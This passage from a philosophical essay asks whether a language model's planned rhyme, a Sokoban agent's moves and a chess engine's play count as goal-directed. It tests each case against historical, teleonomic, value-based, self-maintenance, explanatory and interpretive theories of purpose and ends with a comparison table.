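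The standing objection to all historical theories is that they allow two identical systems to differ in purpose because of their histories. If a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to Claude's weights, the resulting model would write the same couplet, with the same state at the line break, but on these theories nothing in it would have a function. Butlin accepts the parallel conclusion about "swampman", an exact replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. Others prefer what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls forward-looking accounts, which base functions on what a trait is disposed to do. These accounts would treat the two files alike, but they give up what made the historical approach attractive, its explanation of why the state is there.

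### Mayr's programmes

Mayr wanted to keep the useful part of the idea of purpose without these commitments. In 1974 he defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a programme, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it toward an end. A falling stone also reaches an end state, but only through natural laws, so it does not qualify. Some programmes are "open", meaning they can take in further information during an organism's life.

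Writing the couplet easily meets this definition. The weights are the prearranged information, and the programme is open because the first line of the poem determines which ending the model writes toward. The Sokoban agent and Leela also meet the definition.

Mayr's definition also covers too many other things. His simplest example is the weight inside a loaded die, which makes the die tend to land on a certain number. If the couplet is goal-directed only in this sense, the planning experiments were not needed to show it, since an improvising model would also have been running a programme. Mayr could fairly reply that he meant to describe a broad class of processes and never claimed that they all had purposes in a stronger sense, but this leaves the stronger sense unexplained. His definition also mentions being led toward an end, so it needs some other account of what makes a final state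 an end.

### Ends that are good for something

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Mark Bedau argues that an end must be good. He compares a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Both tend toward a certain state, but only the woodpecker is goal-directed. The difference is hard to explain with theories inspired by cybernetics, because they define goals by the way a system tends toward them. Bedau appeals to value instead, since grubs are good for the woodpecker but nothing is good for a pendulum.

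In 1991 he had used the same idea against selected-effects theories, imagining a population of crystals that undergo natural selection in a lifeless world. The crystals have the history these theories require, but he holds that nothing in that world happens for the sake of anything else. If he is right, a history of training would not be enough to give a network purposes either.

Whether ending the couplet with "rabbit" counts as a purpose then depends on whose good matters. The ending is good for the poem and for a reader who enjoys it, so it is a purpose in the same way as a knife's sharpness, which benefits the knife's owner. It is hard to see how the ending could be good for Claude. The word "reward" is misleading here, since a reward is a number that a program uses to adjust weights, and a higher number need not benefit the network.

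One objection to Bedau is that people pursue many ends that are not good for anything. Someone may turn the pages of a telephone directory in order to memorise it, even if memorising it does no good. The natural reply is that the end only has to seem good to the agent. But then the agent must be in a state of valuing the end, and the couplet again raises Woodfield's question of whether the "rabbit" state is enough like a want.

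#### Systems that maintain themselves

Biologists and philosophers in another tradition try to explain where such a good comes from. Mossio and Bich (2014) start from the circular way organisms work. A heart's contractions keep blood moving, which maintains the body that keeps the heart contracting. Because an organism depends on the effects of its own activity, they argue, we can treat its conditions of existence as its goal. This account doesn't require an evolutionary history, so swampman would have purposes as soon as his body began to maintain itself.

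Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply this approach to behaviour. What maintains itself, in their view, is also a web of habits, which grow stronger with use and depend on one another. Particular goals belong to a network of means and ends that ultimately serves to maintain the web. They require three things of goal-directed behaviour:

- It begins in a way that depends on the goal.
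- The agent can adjust to disturbances on the way, or switch to another strategy when something blocks the first.
- It ends in a way that makes a difference. After success, the agent moves on to something else, and after failure, it tries again, tries differently or gives up for another goal.

The couplet satisfies the first requirement, since the line begins from a state that represents its ending. Nobody has tested the second properly. The networks do not meet the third. Barandiaran and Rama say that a robot that halts after completing its task may be indifferent to having completed it, and that missing its designers' goals typically has no consequences for a machine. Claude's weights are the same after a bad couplet as after a good one. The Sokoban agent does better on the first two requirements, and moves on to another box after finishing one, but after training its weights also stay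 the same whether or not it solves the level.

Their main example is an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, and after a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. Similarly, the Sokoban agent sometimes keeps to an established route after a shorter one has opened. For Barandiaran and Rama, the infant's reach is an error because it conflicts with the wider goal of getting the toy, which is part of the infant's whole way of dealing with the world. The agent's route also serves a wider goal, solving the level, but that goal serves no further one.

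García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that theories of this family are inconclusive, partly because non-living processes also meet their criteria. One such process is autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces the substance that speeds it up. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that simple self-sustaining processes lack the web of interdependent activities their theory requires, and they make a similar point about a single habit, which they compare to a parasite. This requirement makes their theory stricter, so the networks are even further from meeting it. A long poem may contain something like a single habit, since each rhyming couplet makes the next one more likely to rhyme, but the habit disappears when the conversation ends.

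### Purpose as a separate kind of explanation

Some philosophers reject the search for the right kind of cause. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor argued that explaining behaviour by a purpose means saying that it occurred because the situation required it for the goal. Being required for the goal is itself the condition that explains the behaviour, so we do not first identify a cause and then discover that it serves the goal. For Taylor, a being is fully purposive only if laws of this form are basic to it and do not follow from laws that do not refer to goals. He considered it an empirical question whether animals meet this condition.

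A network's basic rules are known to be additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. None of them refers to a goal, so on Taylor's account the couplet has no purpose of its own. One objection is that human beings might fail the same test if neuroscience explains their behavior without referring to goals. Taylor accepts that risk, but many would rather conclude that purposes do not depend on the form of the basic laws.

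In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Scott Sehon argues that explanations by purpose are not causal and cannot be reduced to causal ones, but are compatible with a complete physical explanation because they answer a different question. On his account, we identify the purpose of a behaviour by looking for the goal that makes the best sense of it. The behaviour must be well suited to achieving that goal, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs, and the goal must be worth achieving. In Claude's couplet, "like a starving" is well suited to reaching the rhyme word "rabbit", and a rhyme is worth having in a couplet. This explanation fits if Claude is the kind of thing that has beliefs and goals at all, but Sehon's theory provides no method for establishing from the activations whether it is.

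Davidson posed the main problem for such views in 1963. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason, and it is hard to explain the difference except by whether the reason caused the action. The experiments on "a" and "an" contain a similar case. A model may represent "baker" before it writes "a baker" but write "a" by default, so the word fits the goal even though the goal didn't produce it.

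Sehon can reply by asking what the model would have done if the goal had required something else. The two smallest Qwen-3 models would still have written "a" before "accountant", so we have no reason to say they wrote "a" in order to reach "baker". The largest model tested would usually have switched to "an". This is a good way to tell the cases apart, but experimenters find out what a network would have done by intervening on its states, which makes the reply look less like an alternative to causal explanation.

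### Purpose and the observer

Daniel Dennett's theory makes the fewest assumptions about a system's internals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it ought to do. He calls the third strategy the intentional stance. In his view, if it predicts a system reliably, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters. Chess computers are one of his standard examples. Nobody can predict Leela's move by multiplying out its weights by hand, but a strong player who assumes that it wants to win will often guess correctly.

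Dennett raises the objection that a lectern would then believe it is in the best possible place and want to stay there. He replies that this description gains us nothing, because we could already predict that the lectern will stay put. The couplet is a less trivial case because assuming that Claude is trying to reach a rhyme lets us predict a good deal about the end of the line, and knowing which word it has planned also lets us predict something about the middle.

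But a model that improvised could have written the same couplet, and the intentional stance would have worked equally well on it. The discovery that Claude had represented "rabbit" in advance seems relevant to whether it wrote "like" for the sake of "rabbit", but it has no special role in a theory based only on predicting outputs. A defender of the stance can reply that the two models would behave differently over many poems, since an improviser should more often fail to find a rhyme that fits, and that planning matters because of this difference.

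#### Measuring goal-directedness from outside

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from this tradition. They start with a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal improves our predictions of its choices. Suppose a mouse in a maze turns toward some cheese at 90% of its two-way junctions. A random guess gives each turn a probability of 50%, and a hypothesis that fits the mouse's behaviour gives the turn toward the cheese 90%. The average improvement, in bits per choice, is

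0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

If the maze contains no cheese, no turn is better than any other, so the hypothesis predicts nothing and the score is zero however hard the mouse searches. The problem of the missing goal-object therefore affects measurement too.

Their more general objection is that the same behavior can fit several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each description predicts the same turns in most mazes. Similarly, Claude's goal for the end of the line could be the word "rabbit", a word for that animal, or anything that rhymes with "grab it".

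Rajcic and Søgaard also think that looking inside a system will not help identify its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse seeks cheese but registers only something yellow. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each measures only how well a chosen model fits a system.

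The experiment gives little reason to doubt the planning results. Raw weights are an unpromising place to look because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. The experiments on Claude and the Sokoban agent each examined activations within a single network and changed them to see what happened. Their results do not depend on the observer; for example, suppressing the representation of "rabbit" changes the line Claude writes whether or not anyone calls "rabbit" a goal.

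The point about description is stronger, but experiments can rule out some descriptions here too. If Claude's goal were any word that rhymes with "grab it", it should have resisted "green", which it usually did not. If its goal were the exact word, an injected "rabbit" should not have led to "a timid hare". Several descriptions will probably fit the results of any such test, and the choice between them may depend on what we want to explain. The description would then depend on the observer, but in a more limited way than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests. The same is true for people. If someone goes to the kitchen for ginger ale but might have settled for iced tea, we could describe their goal as ginger ale or as a cold drink.

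The theories compare as follows for the couplet and for the Sokoban agent, which several of them treat as the stronger case.

| Theory | What it requires | The couplet | The Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (Woodfield) | A state about the goal, enough like a want, causes the behaviour | Yes, if the "rabbit" state is enough like a want | Yes, on the same condition |
| Etiological formula (Wright) | The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the end | Only through human authors, unless rewards shaped the mechanism | Yes |
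| Selected effects (Millikan, Neander, Garson) | The state exists because of what earlier states of its kind did | Probably a function of predicting the ending; producing a rhyme would need rewards | Yes, if learning can replace selection in a population |
| Learning from consequences (Butlin) | The system learned to produce outputs for what they make possible later | No from next-word training alone; probably yes with rewards for whole couplets | Yes |
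| Teleonomy (Mayr) | A programme leads the process to an end | Yes, but so does a loaded die | Yes |
| Value (Bedau) | The end is good | Good for the reader, not clearly for the model | Not clearly good for the agent |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Rama) | The goal helps to maintain the system that pursues it | No | No |
| Basic laws about goals (Taylor) | No more basic laws explain the behaviour without goals | No | No |
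| Irreducible purpose (Sehon) | The goal makes the best sense of an agent's behaviour | Yes, if the model is an agent at all | Yes, on the same condition |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Treating the system as having goals predicts it well | Yes, but an improvising model might qualify too | Yes |
| Observer-dependence (Rajcic and Søgaard) | None; goals depend on the model an observer chooses | No objective answer | No objective answer |
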